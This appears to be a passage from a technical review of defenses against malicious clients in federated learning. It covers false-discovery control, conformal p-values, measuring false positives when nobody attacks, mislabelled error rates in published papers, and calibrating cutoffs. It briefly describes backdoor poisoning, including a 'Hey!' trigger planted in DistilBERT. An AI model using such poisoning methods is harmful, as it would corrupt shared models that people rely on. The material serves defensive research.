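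The guarantee can fail when the p-values are invalid. *ByMI* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the procedure with p-values from a large-sample approximation, using 149 client machines, a tenth of them malicious, and a target false discovery rate of 10%. On handwritten digits, the procedure caught 99.9% of the malicious machines, but 88.3% of the machines it flagged were honest. It flagged roughly 100 honest machines along with 14 malicious ones.

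Attackers can also interfere with the p-values. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) shows that changing a single test score can sometimes break the procedure's control of false discoveries. In *Distributed Multiple Testing with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), attackers control some of the machines that calculate the p-values and use them to report false ones. A defense that lets clients run the tests, as CrowdGuard does, would have to account for such false reports.

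### ByMI: false discoveries without p-values

Qian and colleagues' own method, ByMI, avoids p-values. Each client splits its data in half at random and sends two gradients, g₁ and g₂, one from each half. The server combines all the first-half gradients into a robust estimate of the honest average, ĝ, and gives each client the score

W = (g₁ − ĝ) · (g₂ − ĝ)

after rescaling the entries. An honest client's two deviations from the average are independent noise, so their product is about as likely to be negative as positive. A malicious client deviates in the same direction both times, which makes W large and positive. The negative scores therefore show how many honest clients to expect among the positive ones. The server removes clients with W ≥ L, where L is the smallest positive cutoff for which

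(1 + number of clients with W ≤ −L) / (number of clients with W ≥ L) ≤ α

In the experiment where Benjamini–Hochberg failed, the main version of ByMI had a false discovery rate of 6.8% and caught 98.1% of the malicious machines. The model had only 200 parameters, and the researchers divided the images among the machines at random.

ByMI also limits how few clients the server can remove, because the numerator of its fraction is at least 1. With α = 0.1, the server must remove at least ten clients or none. In a round of 20 clients with at most nine attackers, any removal would therefore include at least one honest client. To remove only four clients, the operator would have to set α to at least 0.25.

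The method also depends on IID data. If an honest client's data differ from the average, both halves deviate in the same direction and W tends to be positive, just as for an attacker. Qian and colleagues prove a bound on the false discovery rate that loosens as honest clients' scores become asymmetric. If each honest client's W is positive with a probability between 40% and 60%, whatever its magnitude, the bound rises from 10% to 15%.

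The bound cannot hold when the asymmetry is severe, although the printed version places no limit on asymmetry. If every honest score were positive, the bound would still give a maximum of 35%, but the rule would remove every client, most of them honest.

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends ByMI to networks without a central server, where each machine tests its neighbours. It keeps the assumption that all honest machines draw their data from one distribution. A federated server could ask each client for two gradients, which would double the communication, but it cannot make the clients' data IID.

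### Conformal p-values: comparing with scores known to be honest

The remaining approach makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. The server keeps n reference scores from updates it knows to be honest, and compares each new score s with them:

p = (1 + number of reference scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

With 99 reference scores, two of which are at least as high as the new client's, p is 3/100, or 0.03. If the new client is honest and its score comes from the same distribution as the reference scores, the chance that p is at most α is no more than α. This bound holds even if the scores are skewed, because the reference scores are skewed in the same way. SURA comes close to this method by calibrating its constant in a run without attackers.

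With n reference scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so running more tests requires more reference scores. For Benjamini–Hochberg to remove a lone attacker among 20 clients at α = 0.05, the attacker's p-value must be at most 0.0025, which requires at least 399 reference scores. If four of the 20 clients are attackers and all four score above every reference score, 99 reference scores are enough.

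All the clients' p-values depend on the same reference scores, so an unusually low set makes every client look suspicious. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values into one test of the whole round, is not valid under this dependence. In large samples with three clients for every reference score, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of 5%.

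These guarantees also average over possible reference sets, but an operator has only one. With 99 reference scores and a level of 0.05, about one operator in ten would have a long-run false-positive rate above 8%. Bates and colleagues propose adjusted p-values that are valid for most individual reference sets. With 1,000 reference scores, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

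The hard part for a federated server is finding reference scores that it knows came from honest clients. It could use scores from earlier rounds, but some may have come from attackers. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) finds that such contamination usually makes the test too cautious about flagging outliers. If five of 99 reference scores came from earlier attackers and were higher than the current attacker's score, the current attacker's p-value would be at least 0.06, and a test at the 0.05 level would miss the attack.

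Contamination has the opposite effect when the attackers' scores are low. If 30 of the 99 scores came from attackers who scored below every honest client, the false-positive rate at the 0.05 level would be 7%.

Bashari and colleagues show that cleaning a reference set by trimming high scores raises the false-positive rate, because trimming discards honest clients along with attackers. In a federated system, the error would compound each time the server replaced its reference set with the updates its filter had accepted. A server that starts with a large clean set and a level of 0.05 rejects the 5% of honest updates with the highest scores. It rejects 9.75% after one replacement and 40% after nine.

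Bashari and colleagues address this problem by having a person check the highest-scoring examples and remove only the true outliers. A federated server cannot easily do that, because it never sees the data behind an update.

If the server has clean data that resembles the clients' data, it could instead use that to simulate honest clients. It would also have to update the reference scores as honest updates shrink during training.

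A false-positive rate of 5% is an average over clients. With non-IID data, even a server with a perfect reference set could have this rate in a federation of 20 by rejecting the same honest client in every round.

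## Measuring false positives when nobody attacks

In a simulation, researchers control every client, so they can easily measure how often a filter rejects honest updates in attack-free rounds. They make all the clients honest, train a model with the filter on, and count the rejections.

### A procedure

1. Give the clients data that differ as much as they do in the real system.
2. Train the shared model from the first round to the last with the filter on. Then train it again with plain averaging, using the same clients, starting model and random seed.
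3. In every round, record each client's scores and whether the filter rejected its update.
4. Calculate the share of honest updates that the filter rejected and the share of rounds in which it rejected anyone.
5. Break both figures down by client, to see whether a few clients account for most of the rejections.
6. Compare the accuracy of the two final models, overall and on each client's kind of data.

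Step 4 requires both shares because the false-positive rate alone doesn't show how rejections are spread across rounds. A filter that rejects one of 20 clients in every round has a false-positive rate of 5%, and so does a filter that rejects ten of the 20 in every tenth round. The second filter rejects no updates in 90% of rounds and half of them in the rest.

The run should include the early rounds. Krauß and Dmitrienko expect filters to be less accurate then, because honest clients that start from a poor model can move towards different solutions. The filter should also remove the updates it rejects, not just log its decisions. If it keeps rejecting a client, the shared model never learns from that client's data, so the client's later updates may stay unusual and the filter may reject those too.

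For step 6, Rieger and colleagues require that, without an attack, the model trained with the filter give the same output for every input as a model trained with plain averaging. A filter that rejects no updates meets this requirement automatically.

### How many rounds are enough

Suppose a filter rejects none of N honest updates. If its decisions are independent, the highest false-positive rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

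1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For a single round of 20 clients, this is 14%. The limit falls to 3% with 100 updates and to 1% with 300.

Decisions within a round are not independent, because most filters compare the updates with one another and a single alarm can remove several clients. Counting each round as one observation is safer. A run of 100 rounds without a rejection then shows that the filter rejects someone in at most about 3% of rounds. Rounds are also related if the same clients return with the same data, so the researcher should repeat the run with several divisions of the data.

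Rates for single clients take longer to establish. To show that a filter rejects a particular client less than 5% of the time, the researcher needs 59 rounds in which it never rejects that client. Some clients will also have high rejection rates by chance. If a filter independently rejected each of 20 clients 5% of the time over 100 rounds, each client would lose five updates on average, but at least one client would have a 44% chance of losing ten or more. A second run with the same data and a new random seed would show whether the filter rejects the same client most often again.

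### Papers that reverse the labels

Some papers swap the meanings of "positive" and "negative", so published error rates need checking before they are compared with measured rates. The MESAS paper's figures for simple clustering, an "FPR of 100%" and a false-negative rate of 81%, make sense only if "positive" means honest.

The 81% fits the share of honest updates that the filter rejected, since nine of 11 is 81.8%. It cannot be a share of the nine malicious updates, because seven of nine is 78% and eight of nine is 89%. The filter's only correct decisions would then be accepting the other two honest updates, and two out of 20 is the reported accuracy of 10%.

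Yet Krauß and Dmitrienko use "FPR" in its usual sense when they warn that BayBFed could have a high FPR without an attack. A few paragraphs earlier, they criticize Krum for a high "FNR" without any adversaries. That FNR can only refer to honest updates, because a round without adversaries contains no malicious updates to miss.

The same check changes the meaning of several results for MESAS itself.

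| Experiment | Result as printed | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger only on correctly labelled photographs ("clean-label") | FNR of 81% | 9 of 11 |
| Faint noise over the whole photograph ("pervasive") | five FNs | 5 of 11 |
| Random labels | FNR of 0.09% | 1 of 11 |

The paper reports that MESAS detected every poisoned model in the pervasive experiment, so the five errors must be honest updates. The 0.09% is probably a fraction with a percent sign added by mistake, because one out of 11 is 0.09, or 9%. MESAS classified 95% of clients correctly in that experiment, or one error in 20.

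Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute the clean-label result to a rare coincidence, in which attackers make up almost half the round and one honest client is an outlier. The outlier counts toward the attackers' side, which is then no longer the minority. Krauß and Dmitrienko could not reproduce the situation on purpose, and they add that MESAS still averaged only honest updates.

MESAS marks clients separately on each score, which suggests how it could have rejected both groups. Suppose two honest clients landed in the attackers' cluster on one score. That cluster would then be the larger one, with 11 members, so the server would mark the other nine honest clients. If another score separated the nine attackers from the honest clients, the server would mark them as well, leaving two honest clients. The footnote mentions only one outlier, which would make the clusters equal at ten each, so this may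 not be exactly what happened.

For SqueezeNet, a small network, the paper reports "one FN" in one place and "one FP" in another, and the accuracy figures don't settle which is right because they fit neither description well. Backdoor accuracy was 10.80% with MESAS, 10.32% with no defense and 5.82% when the server averaged only honest updates. A filter that made a single mistake should have come much closer to 5.82%.

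One row of CrowdGuard's results has the same problem. It lists both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate as 100% for the first round of training from scratch. Under the definitions in the paper's appendix, CrowdGuard would have rejected all 20 models. According to the text, it accepted all 20, which fits the row if "positive" means honest. In the usual terms, where "positive" means malicious, the false-positive rate was 0% and the false-negative rate was 100%. The paper's comparison with other defenses does follow the appendix. FoolsGold's precision of 47.4%, for example, is what results from rejecting nine malicious and ten honest models.

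### Evidence from rounds without attackers

Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that MESAS is harmless when nobody attacks, but they report no experiment in which it ran with only honest clients. Their 100-round experiment includes an attack-free run, but only as a baseline for accuracy.

Rounds with attackers provide some indirect evidence about false positives without an attack. MESAS's last pass may cover only honest clients, so Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that their experiments also test lower shares of attackers, down to zero. In the main comparison, the last pass accepted all 11 honest clients, but a sample this small is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 24%. The last pass also covers only clients that survived the earlier passes, so the most unusual honest clients may already have been removed.

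Some of the paper's results suggest that this happened. In each of six experiments with IID data, the model trained with MESAS had a main-task accuracy of 63.36%, compared with 63.57% from averaging all 11 honest updates. The text mentions one wrongly classified client in only two of the six. The honest updates appear to have been the same in every experiment, so MESAS probably rejected the same honest client all six times, even though every client had the same mix of photographs.

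The main comparison also used those 11 honest updates, and its last pass flagged nothing. MESAS therefore probably removed the honest client in an earlier pass, while attackers were still present. If so, the attack caused the mistake, which is little evidence of how often MESAS would reject that client in a round without attackers.

The paper does not report how many honest clients MESAS rejected when data differed freely between clients. Averaging all the honest updates and no others gave a main-task accuracy of 32.45% and a backdoor accuracy of 12.71%. MESAS gave 37.52% and 2.37%, so it must have accepted a different set of updates. It probably rejected the attackers along with some honest clients whose updates made the model worse on the test photographs.

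Rieger and colleagues tested CrowdGuard with 20 clients, all honest. Eight of them had the same main class, for example only red cars. This is a good test because eight similar clients can look like cooperating attackers. CrowdGuard rejected none of them. The paper does not report how many rounds the experiment lasted. If it lasted one round, the result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 14%.

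An experiment in the same paper with only one attacker among 100 clients gives a tighter limit on the false-positive rate. CrowdGuard caught the attacker and accepted all 99 honest models, so the rate was at most 3% if the decisions were independent.

The claimed advantage of tests over thresholds in attack-free rounds thus rests on argument. Krauß and Dmitrienko did not measure it for MESAS, and Rieger and colleagues did not compare CrowdGuard with a threshold rule in its all-honest round. Some of the best evidence comes from BaFFLe, which uses a fixed quorum and discarded 2.1% to 2.9% of clean rounds. Some rules clearly fail even without an experiment. For example, a rule that keeps only below-average scores must always reject at least one client.

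### Why rates from attacked rounds do not carry over

Abacha and colleagues list good behaviour in attack-free rounds among their design goals for FedSurrogate. They ran plain averaging without attackers as a baseline for larger federations, but they measured false-positive rates in rounds where a fifth of the clients were malicious.

In their experiments, FLAME rejected between 31.4% and 32.0% of honest updates in all 12 combinations of four datasets and three attacks. Such a steady rate probably comes from the rule itself. Five of 16 honest clients is 31.25%, so FLAME seems to have kept about 11 clients per round, the smallest possible majority of 20. If it also kept 11 when all 20 were honest, it would reject nine, a false-positive rate of 45%.

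In every combination, Snowball rejected about 87.6% of honest updates (14 of 16), along with nearly all the attackers' updates. It therefore seems to have kept two clients per round. With 20 honest clients, keeping only two would mean rejecting 18, or 90%.

The MESAS experiments suggest that the false positive rate can also fall when the attackers leave. An operator therefore cannot assume that a rate measured during an attack is too high or too low as an estimate of the rate without attackers.

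### Most rejections are mistakes when attacks are rare

Suppose a filter catches 95% of malicious updates and rejects 5% of honest ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 updates.

| Malicious share | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4,275 | 275 | 94% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 0% |

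The filter is equally accurate in every row. In most of the experiments described here, 20% to 45% of clients were malicious, so a rejected client was likely to be an attacker. In a system where 1% of updates are malicious, about five of every six updates the same filter rejected would be honest. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for 90% of rejections to be correct.

False positives matter especially if the operator bans clients whose updates are rejected. Rieger and colleagues consider it an advantage of filters that the server can identify malicious clients and permanently exclude them. If 1% of updates were malicious, a server that banned clients after one rejection would mostly ban honest ones.

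A test of the whole round can help if attacks come in bursts. Its false-positive rate in attack-free rounds is the share of rounds with a false alarm multiplied by the average share of clients removed per alarm. If the test raises a false alarm in 5% of attack-free rounds and a quarter of the clients are removed each time, the rate is 1.25%. This holds only if the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, which is harder to ensure when the server runs hundreds of tests per round.

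### How much accuracy a filter costs

The effect of a given false-positive rate depends on the task. On all four datasets that Abacha and colleagues used, FLAME rejected about 32% of honest updates and Snowball rejected about 88%. The table gives main-task accuracy averaged over three attacks.

| Dataset | Plain averaging | FLAME | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 99.16% | 98.90% | 98.83% |
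| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 90.05% | 86.79% | 75.03% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | 90.05% | 83.30% | 54.86% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 69.75% | 56.75% | 44.93% |

On handwritten digits, Snowball lost a third of a percentage point of accuracy while rejecting seven out of eight honest updates. A researcher who tested it on digits and looked only at accuracy would have concluded it was harmless. FLAME's losses grew from 0.3 points on digits to 13 points on CIFAR-100 at almost the same false-positive rate. The noise FLAME adds accounts for part of this. The paper's text gives smaller losses for FLAME on the two photograph datasets, 4.35 and 9.93 points, because it compares FLAME with FedSurrogate instead of plain averaging.

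Accuracy can rise when a filter rejects honest clients. In CrowdGuard's comparison with other defenses, Krum rejected all 11 honest models and selected a malicious one, yet main-task accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 62.0% without an attack. Each client here had photographs of only one class, so a few honest updates could make the shared model worse at the other nine. FoolsGold accepted one of the 11 honest models, and accuracy fell to 10%, no better than giving the same answer for every photograph.

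Some studies measure only accuracy. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, define an attack's impact as the difference between the model's accuracy without attackers and its accuracy under attack. Their definition doesn't specify whether the defense is also active in the run without attackers. If it is, the harm from rejecting honest clients lowers both accuracies and can cancel out in the difference, so a filter that always rejected half the honest clients could appear harmless.

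### Clients with rare data

Overall accuracy can hide serious harm to a few clients. Suppose one hospital has all the training examples of a rare disease, which makes up 1% of the test set. If the filter rejects that hospital in every round, the model's accuracy on the disease might fall from 80% to zero, but overall accuracy would fall by only 0.8 points. The procedure above therefore compares accuracy on each client's kind of data.

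In Krauß and Dmitrienko's hardest setting, one of the 20 clients had 2,461 photographs of one class, 99 of another and none of the other eight. It held a third of all the photographs of its main class. The client with the next most lopsided data held 27% of the photographs of its main class. A filter that rejected the first client would remove a large part of the federation's data on one class, although FedMAST's results showed that lopsided data do not guarantee rejection.

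Rieger and colleagues tested an extreme version with ten clients, six honest and four malicious, each holding a different class. Rejecting any honest client would have removed the only honest source of a class, and CrowdGuard rejected none. This is encouraging, but six honest clients are too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 39%.

### Clipping and down-weighting instead of removal

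Centred clipping, which Yue and colleagues include in their comparison, limits the influence of unusual updates without deciding who is malicious. The server keeps a reference r, based on updates from earlier rounds, and pulls each new update towards it:

U(clipped) = r + min(1, ρ / ‖U − r‖) × (U − r)

Centred clipping leaves updates within a distance ρ of the reference unchanged. An update at distance 4ρ keeps a quarter of its difference from the reference. An honest client with unusual data therefore still moves the model in its own direction, though by less than under plain averaging. Centred clipping does not reliably protect against attacks, since in Yue and colleagues' experiments it failed completely on all three tasks against an attack that also used information from earlier rounds.

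Down-weighting flagged updates instead of discarding them preserves some of the honest contribution but also lets in some of the malicious one. In the example with 1% malicious updates, suppose the server gives flagged updates 0.3 of the normal weight, the value FedSurrogate uses for clients it judges malicious. The 495 wrongly flagged honest updates then count as much as 149 full ones instead of none. But the 95 malicious updates that the filter caught now count as much as 29 full ones, which raises the total malicious weight from the 5 it missed to about 34. An attacker who knows the weight can also cancel the reduction by multiplying the update by 3.3, so the server needs to limit the length of updates as well.

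FedSurrogate reduces this risk by also replacing a flagged model's five most suspicious layers. If the client was honest, however, those layers may contain what was unusual about its data, and replacing them discards it completely.

Methods that keep every client can reduce accuracy more than methods that remove some. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested one that sets each parameter to the median of the clients' values. In their main comparison, it reduced main-task accuracy to 51.22%, compared with 63.57% from averaging the honest updates. Ordinary clipping barely affected accuracy but left the backdoor almost fully effective.

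In one experiment, FLTrust gave seven of the 11 honest clients a weight of zero and gave the malicious updates higher weights than the honest ones. In the 100-round experiment, it gave every update a weight of zero after round 45.

Krauß and Dmitrienko suggest loosening the filter until it rejects no honest clients, then using a method such as clipping to limit the influence of any attackers who get through. This suits a system where attacks are rare, provided the clipping limit is high enough to leave most honest updates unchanged.

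The false-positive rate is a poor measure for methods that change clients' weights, because it depends on which weight counts as a rejection. Krauß and Dmitrienko count an FLTrust client as rejected only if its weight is zero, while Abacha and colleagues count a FoolsGold client as rejected if its weight is below 0.5. A client with a weight of 0.001 would be rejected only under the second convention. Researchers should instead record each honest client's share of the total weight in attack-free rounds and compare it with the equal share it would have under plain averaging.

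## Moving a rule to another task

Krauß and Dmitrienko claim application independence as the second advantage of statistical tests. Neither tests nor cutoffs computed from each round depend on the units of the scores, but nearly all of these rules still contain a fixed number that may be wrong for a new task.

### Which numbers an operator must reset

| Rule | Number to set | What can make it wrong |
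|---|---|---|
| Bound on an update's length | the bound, M | model, learning rate, amount of data, stage of training |
| Keep scores below the mean | none | nothing to reset, but the false-positive rate depends on the shape of the scores |
| Mean or median plus a margin | the multiplier, λ | shape of the honest scores |
| Remove the m highest scores | m | number of attackers, number of clients |
| Statistical test | significance level | shape of the honest scores, number of clients, number of tests |

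A cutoff without units still depends on the task, because the share of honest clients it rejects depends on how their scores are distributed. SURA's cutoff of 2.03, for instance, rejects 2.1% of honest clients if their scores follow a normal distribution, but 11.7% if a new task gives exponential scores. The λ in *TinyGuard* has the same problem.

Khan and colleagues remove the m updates with the highest scores. This rule requires an estimate of the number of attackers instead of a score threshold, and one cannot estimate that number from past scores. If a federation grows from 20 clients to 100 and m stays at five, the share of malicious clients the filter can tolerate falls from 25% to 5%.

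### Three significance levels for three kinds of data

MESAS uses a significance level of 0.0001 for IID data, rising to 0.001 and then 0.03 as clients' data become more varied. Krauß and Dmitrienko call this dependence on the data the "major limitation" of MESAS. In their experiments, the right level depended only on how the data were distributed, but they warn that a new task may need other values. They leave setting these values automatically to future work.

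The likely reason to raise the level for varied data is that varied honest clients make attackers harder for the tests to detect. They also cause more false alarms, which alone would favor a lower level. In the earlier round with 11 honest clients and nine attackers, the t-test gave a p-value of five in a million. If the attackers stay at 1.26 to 1.34 but the honest scores are spread evenly from 0.90 to 1.10 instead of 0.95 to 1.05, the two groups are still well apart, yet t falls from 6.4 to 3.1 and the p-value rises to 0.006. No other check gives a smaller p-value, so the server would catch the attack at a level of 0.03 and miss it at 0.001 or 0.0001.

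The earlier round of 20 honest clients, six of them with unusual data, gave a p-value of 0.004. Any significance level high enough to detect the attack, which gave a p-value of 0.006, would also raise a false alarm in that honest round, so no level classifies both rounds correctly.

In a simulation, researchers divide the data among the clients themselves, so they know how much it varies from client to client. A real server receives only updates. It could ask clients how many examples of each class they have, but that would reveal private information, and malicious clients could lie. It also can't safely infer the variation from the scores, because widely spread scores may come from varied data or from an attack, and the test is supposed to distinguish the two. The variation can also change, for example if a children's hospital joins a group of general hospitals that had similar data.

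Changing the model can also change the number of false alarms, even if the data stay the same, because MESAS runs its tests on every layer. One network that Krauß and Dmitrienko trained on handwritten digits has five layers with parameters and needs 108 tests per pass, while a network with 20 such layers would need 378. At a significance level of 0.001, if each test's false-alarm rate matched that level, MESAS would raise about 11 false alarms per 100 attack-free rounds on the small network and 38 on the large one.

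### How MESAS did on other tasks

The table shows backdoor accuracy after one attacked round. The third column shows what it would be if the server could identify the attackers and averaged only the 11 honest updates.

| Task | No defense | Honest updates only | MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 2.92% | 0.45% | 0.42% |
| MNIST, five-layer network | 2.35% | 0.54% | 0.53% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 8.01% | 1.06% | 0.70% |
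| CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet | 10.32% | 5.82% | 10.80% |
| CIFAR-10, similar imbalance across clients | 63.66% | 1.40% | 1.40% |
| CIFAR-10, data differ freely, round 50 | 77.37% | 12.71% | 2.37% |
| The same, with 20 clients drawn from 100 | 70.58% | 15.14% | 2.00% |
| CIFAR-10, data differ freely, round one | 80.85% | 37.97% | 41.64% |

Krauß and Dmitrienko also tested MESAS on text. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge whether sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews, were positive or negative. The attackers labelled every sentence beginning with "Hey!" as negative. Krauß and Dmitrienko report that MESAS classified every client correctly, but give no accuracies for this experiment.

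The digit, traffic-sign and text experiments presumably all used the level for IID data. If so, one level worked for both images and text, which supports part of the claim that MESAS is independent of the application. But the first four attacks in the table hardly worked even without a defense, so they show whether MESAS could recognise attackers, not whether it could stop a strong backdoor on a new task. Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that stronger attacks would be easier to detect.

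Several of the paper's descriptions do not match its tables. It reports perfect detection on traffic signs, but main-task accuracy was 85.12% with MESAS and 85.77% when all the honest updates were averaged, so MESAS cannot have accepted exactly the 11 honest clients. FoolsGold had exactly the same main-task and backdoor accuracy as MESAS, so the two defenses probably accepted the same clients. For the experiment with a similar imbalance across clients, the text reports two false positives, but both accuracies equal those of the honest average to two decimal places, as expected if detection had made no errors.

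The clearest failure is on SqueezeNet, where MESAS did slightly worse than no defense. Simple clustering, which had made the attack much worse in the main comparison, achieved 5.82% on SqueezeNet, the same as averaging only the honest updates. It also matched the honest average in both digit experiments. A defense's ranking on one task is therefore weak evidence of its ranking on another.

The backdoor accuracy of 41.64% in round one is close to the 37.97% that a server averaging only honest updates would have had, because one round of training on such uneven data left the model giving the attackers' answer by mistake. The paper's claim that MESAS outperformed the other defenses here is still wrong for the basic attack, where FLTrust had a lower backdoor accuracy (23.02%) and a higher main-task accuracy (57.27% against 35.08% for MESAS). When the attackers also scaled their updates, MESAS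 had the lower backdoor accuracy, 15.58% against 23.05% for FLTrust.

These two rounds are also a poor comparison of early and late training, because the model at the start of the round-one test already classified 59.52% of ordinary photographs correctly, while the model in the round-50 test classified only 36.51% correctly.

### Did FedGrad's rule fail, or its score?

Numeric cutoffs can also work on several tasks. BayBFed's developers tested their cutoff, which has no constant to retune, on five datasets. Other cutoffs have carried over less well. In their comparison, Abacha and colleagues tested AlignIns, which filters clients by standardised scores for the direction and signs of their updates. In the basic backdoor attack on CIFAR-100, it caught every attacker and rejected 6.2% of honest updates. In the same kind of attack on Fashion-MNIST, it caught 29.7% of malicious updates and rejected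 57.5% of honest ones.

FedGrad did worse still. The table shows its results against Neurotoxin, an attack that hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change.

| Dataset | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45.5% | 80.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 100% |

On the last two datasets, the shared model learned almost entirely from the attackers, and backdoor accuracy exceeded 99.9%.

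*FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) scores clients on changes to the model's last layer, summed separately for each class. Attackers who train on the same backdoor tend to produce similar patterns, while honest clients with non-IID data produce more varied ones, especially early in training. The first filter therefore looks for clients whose patterns are suspiciously similar. Honest models grow more alike as training continues, and after a set number of rounds the server adds a second filter. It then uses trust scores based on earlier rounds to clear some of the suspects.

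On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, FedGrad separated honest and malicious updates almost perfectly but labelled the two groups the wrong way round. Reversing every decision would have caught 99% of malicious updates and rejected at most 2% of honest ones. The scores therefore contained useful information, since otherwise FedGrad would have rejected both kinds of update at about the same rate. This suggests that the error came from the rule's assumption about which group is malicious.

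The trust scores may have made the mistake permanent. FedGrad caught 1.0% of malicious updates, which is four of the 400 that four attackers sent over 100 rounds. It may have caught all four attackers in a single round and then trusted them in the other 99. This is a guess from the rates alone, and it fits the digit results less well. FedGrad caught every attacker when the same attack was used on Fashion-MNIST, so the task must matter too.

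Nguyen and colleagues report backdoor accuracy below 8% and nearly perfect detection. One constant in their filter, the round in which the second filter starts, depends on the stage of training, so a model that learns more slowly would presumably need a later start.

A significance test would not have solved this problem, because it can give evidence that a round contains two groups of updates but cannot identify the malicious one. MESAS uses the size of the groups to identify it.

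### Calibrating a rule on past rounds

An operator can avoid borrowing a number from another task by estimating it on the new one.

1. Collect the scores from rounds believed to be honest, using the same model, training settings and kinds of clients as the real system.
2. Set the latest of these rounds aside.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate and put the cutoff at the matching quantile of the remaining scores.
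4. Count how many of the held-out scores exceed the cutoff, in total and for each client.
5. Repeat the calculation as training proceeds, and whenever the model or the client population changes.

Suppose a server has 40 such rounds with 20 clients each, the score is the length of the update, and the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 2%. The operator sets the cutoff so that ten of the 500 scores from the first 25 rounds lie above it, say at 1.20. About six of the 300 scores from the last 15 rounds should then exceed 1.20.

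If 15 scores exceed the cutoff, it is probably too strict for the later rounds. With independent scores and a true rate of 2%, a count that high would occur about 0.1% of the time. If nine exceed it, chance is a reasonable explanation, unless most of them belong to one client.

A very low count is also a warning. If only one score exceeds 1.20, a false-positive rate of 0.3%, honest updates have probably become shorter while the cutoff stayed the same. Malicious updates can then be longer relative to honest ones and still pass. The operator should recalculate the cutoff from recent rounds, for example the last 20, which supply 400 scores.

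Using only recent rounds keeps the cutoff current but leaves fewer scores to set it from. If honest updates shrink by 1% per round, a cutoff set 50 rounds ago is 65% too high. A window of five rounds follows the change more closely but holds only 100 scores, so a cutoff that excludes the top 2% depends on the two highest scores.

Kim and colleagues calibrate SURA only once. This is safer than calibrating a bound on update length only once, because SURA standardises the scores in each round. A change in the scale of the scores therefore does no harm, though a change in the shape of their distribution still can.

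The new sample must include the scores of updates the filter rejected in rounds the operator still believes were honest. Otherwise the cutoff keeps tightening, as it does when conformal p-values are computed from filtered reference scores.

Keeping every score is also risky, because some may come from attackers. Suppose one of the 20 clients is malicious in each of the last 20 rounds and always scores higher than every honest client. The 400 scores then include 20 malicious ones. A 2% cutoff has only eight scores above it, so the other 12 malicious scores lie at or below the cutoff. If the attacker continues this way, the server will accept about 60% of the malicious updates. If malicious scores made up only 1% of the sample, the cutoff would lie among the honest scores and the filter would catch every malicious update.

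The same procedure can set a significance level. For MESAS, the operator would record the smallest p-value from the first pass of each attack-free round. With 200 rounds and an acceptable false-alarm rate of 5% per round, the operator would set the level so that ten of the 200 recorded p-values fall below it. The operator doesn't need to know whether the data are IID, and the calculation allows for correlated tests and skewed honest scores. It needs far more rounds than calibrating a cutoff does, since each round supplies one p-value instead of 20 scores. The 3σ rule would need its own calibration. The level may also be too low to detect some attacks, because it is based only on attack-free rounds.

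### Baselines learned in the first rounds

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, build calibration into the filter. The server treats the first few rounds as free of attackers. In each of these "safe rounds", it measures how similar the clients' last-layer updates are, splits the clients into two clusters and keeps the main one. It records the mean and standard deviation of that cluster's similarity scores, then averages them over the safe rounds to get μ and σ. After that, it accepts a client only if

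|similarity − μ| / σ ≤ z

where z is a preset limit. The operator does not have to guess a similarity cutoff for each dataset, because the server learns one. However, μ and σ stay fixed for the rest of training, and they describe only the main cluster. An honest client with unusual data may fall outside that cluster in the safe rounds and be too far from μ in every later round.

Sameera and colleagues tested GShield on two sets of network traffic and two sets of images, against attackers who relabelled one class as another. In one network dataset with 25% malicious clients and five safe rounds, the model recognised 76.8% of the attacked class with GShield and less than 0.3% with each of four other defenses. The gap was smaller for clothing photographs, at 92.3% with GShield and 88.8% with the best alternative. GShield therefore worked on quite different data, but Sameera and colleagues measured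 only the model's accuracy, not how many honest clients GShield rejected.

In every test, the attackers joined only after the safe rounds ended, which was after round 5, 10 or 15. The filter depends heavily on their absence from those rounds. Suppose a clean start gives μ = 0.80 and σ = 0.05. With z = 2, the server accepts similarities from 0.70 to 0.90 and rejects an attacker at 0.60. Now suppose six of the 25 clients in each safe round are attackers with similarities around 0.60, and the clustering fails to separate them. Then μ falls to 0.75 and σ rises to 0.10, so the server accepts everything from about 0.55 to 0.95, including the typical attacker, for the rest of training.

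The choice of cluster can make this worse. The paper describes the main cluster as both the largest and the densest, but six nearly identical attackers can form a denser cluster than 19 varied honest clients. A server that chose the main cluster by density would then learn the attackers' profile as the normal one.

Early rounds can also be misleading when they contain no attacks. Sameera and colleagues found that their models began to converge after about 50 rounds, so even 15 attack-free rounds cover only the period when honest updates are changing fastest.

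FedMAST can learn a baseline in two ways. In the main experiments, Subramanian and colleagues gave it a frozen history of 50 attack-free rounds. Without such a history, it accepts updates for two warm-up rounds and then builds a rolling baseline from the last 20 rounds. This baseline includes only accepted updates with low suspicion scores and excludes any round that looks suspicious as a whole.

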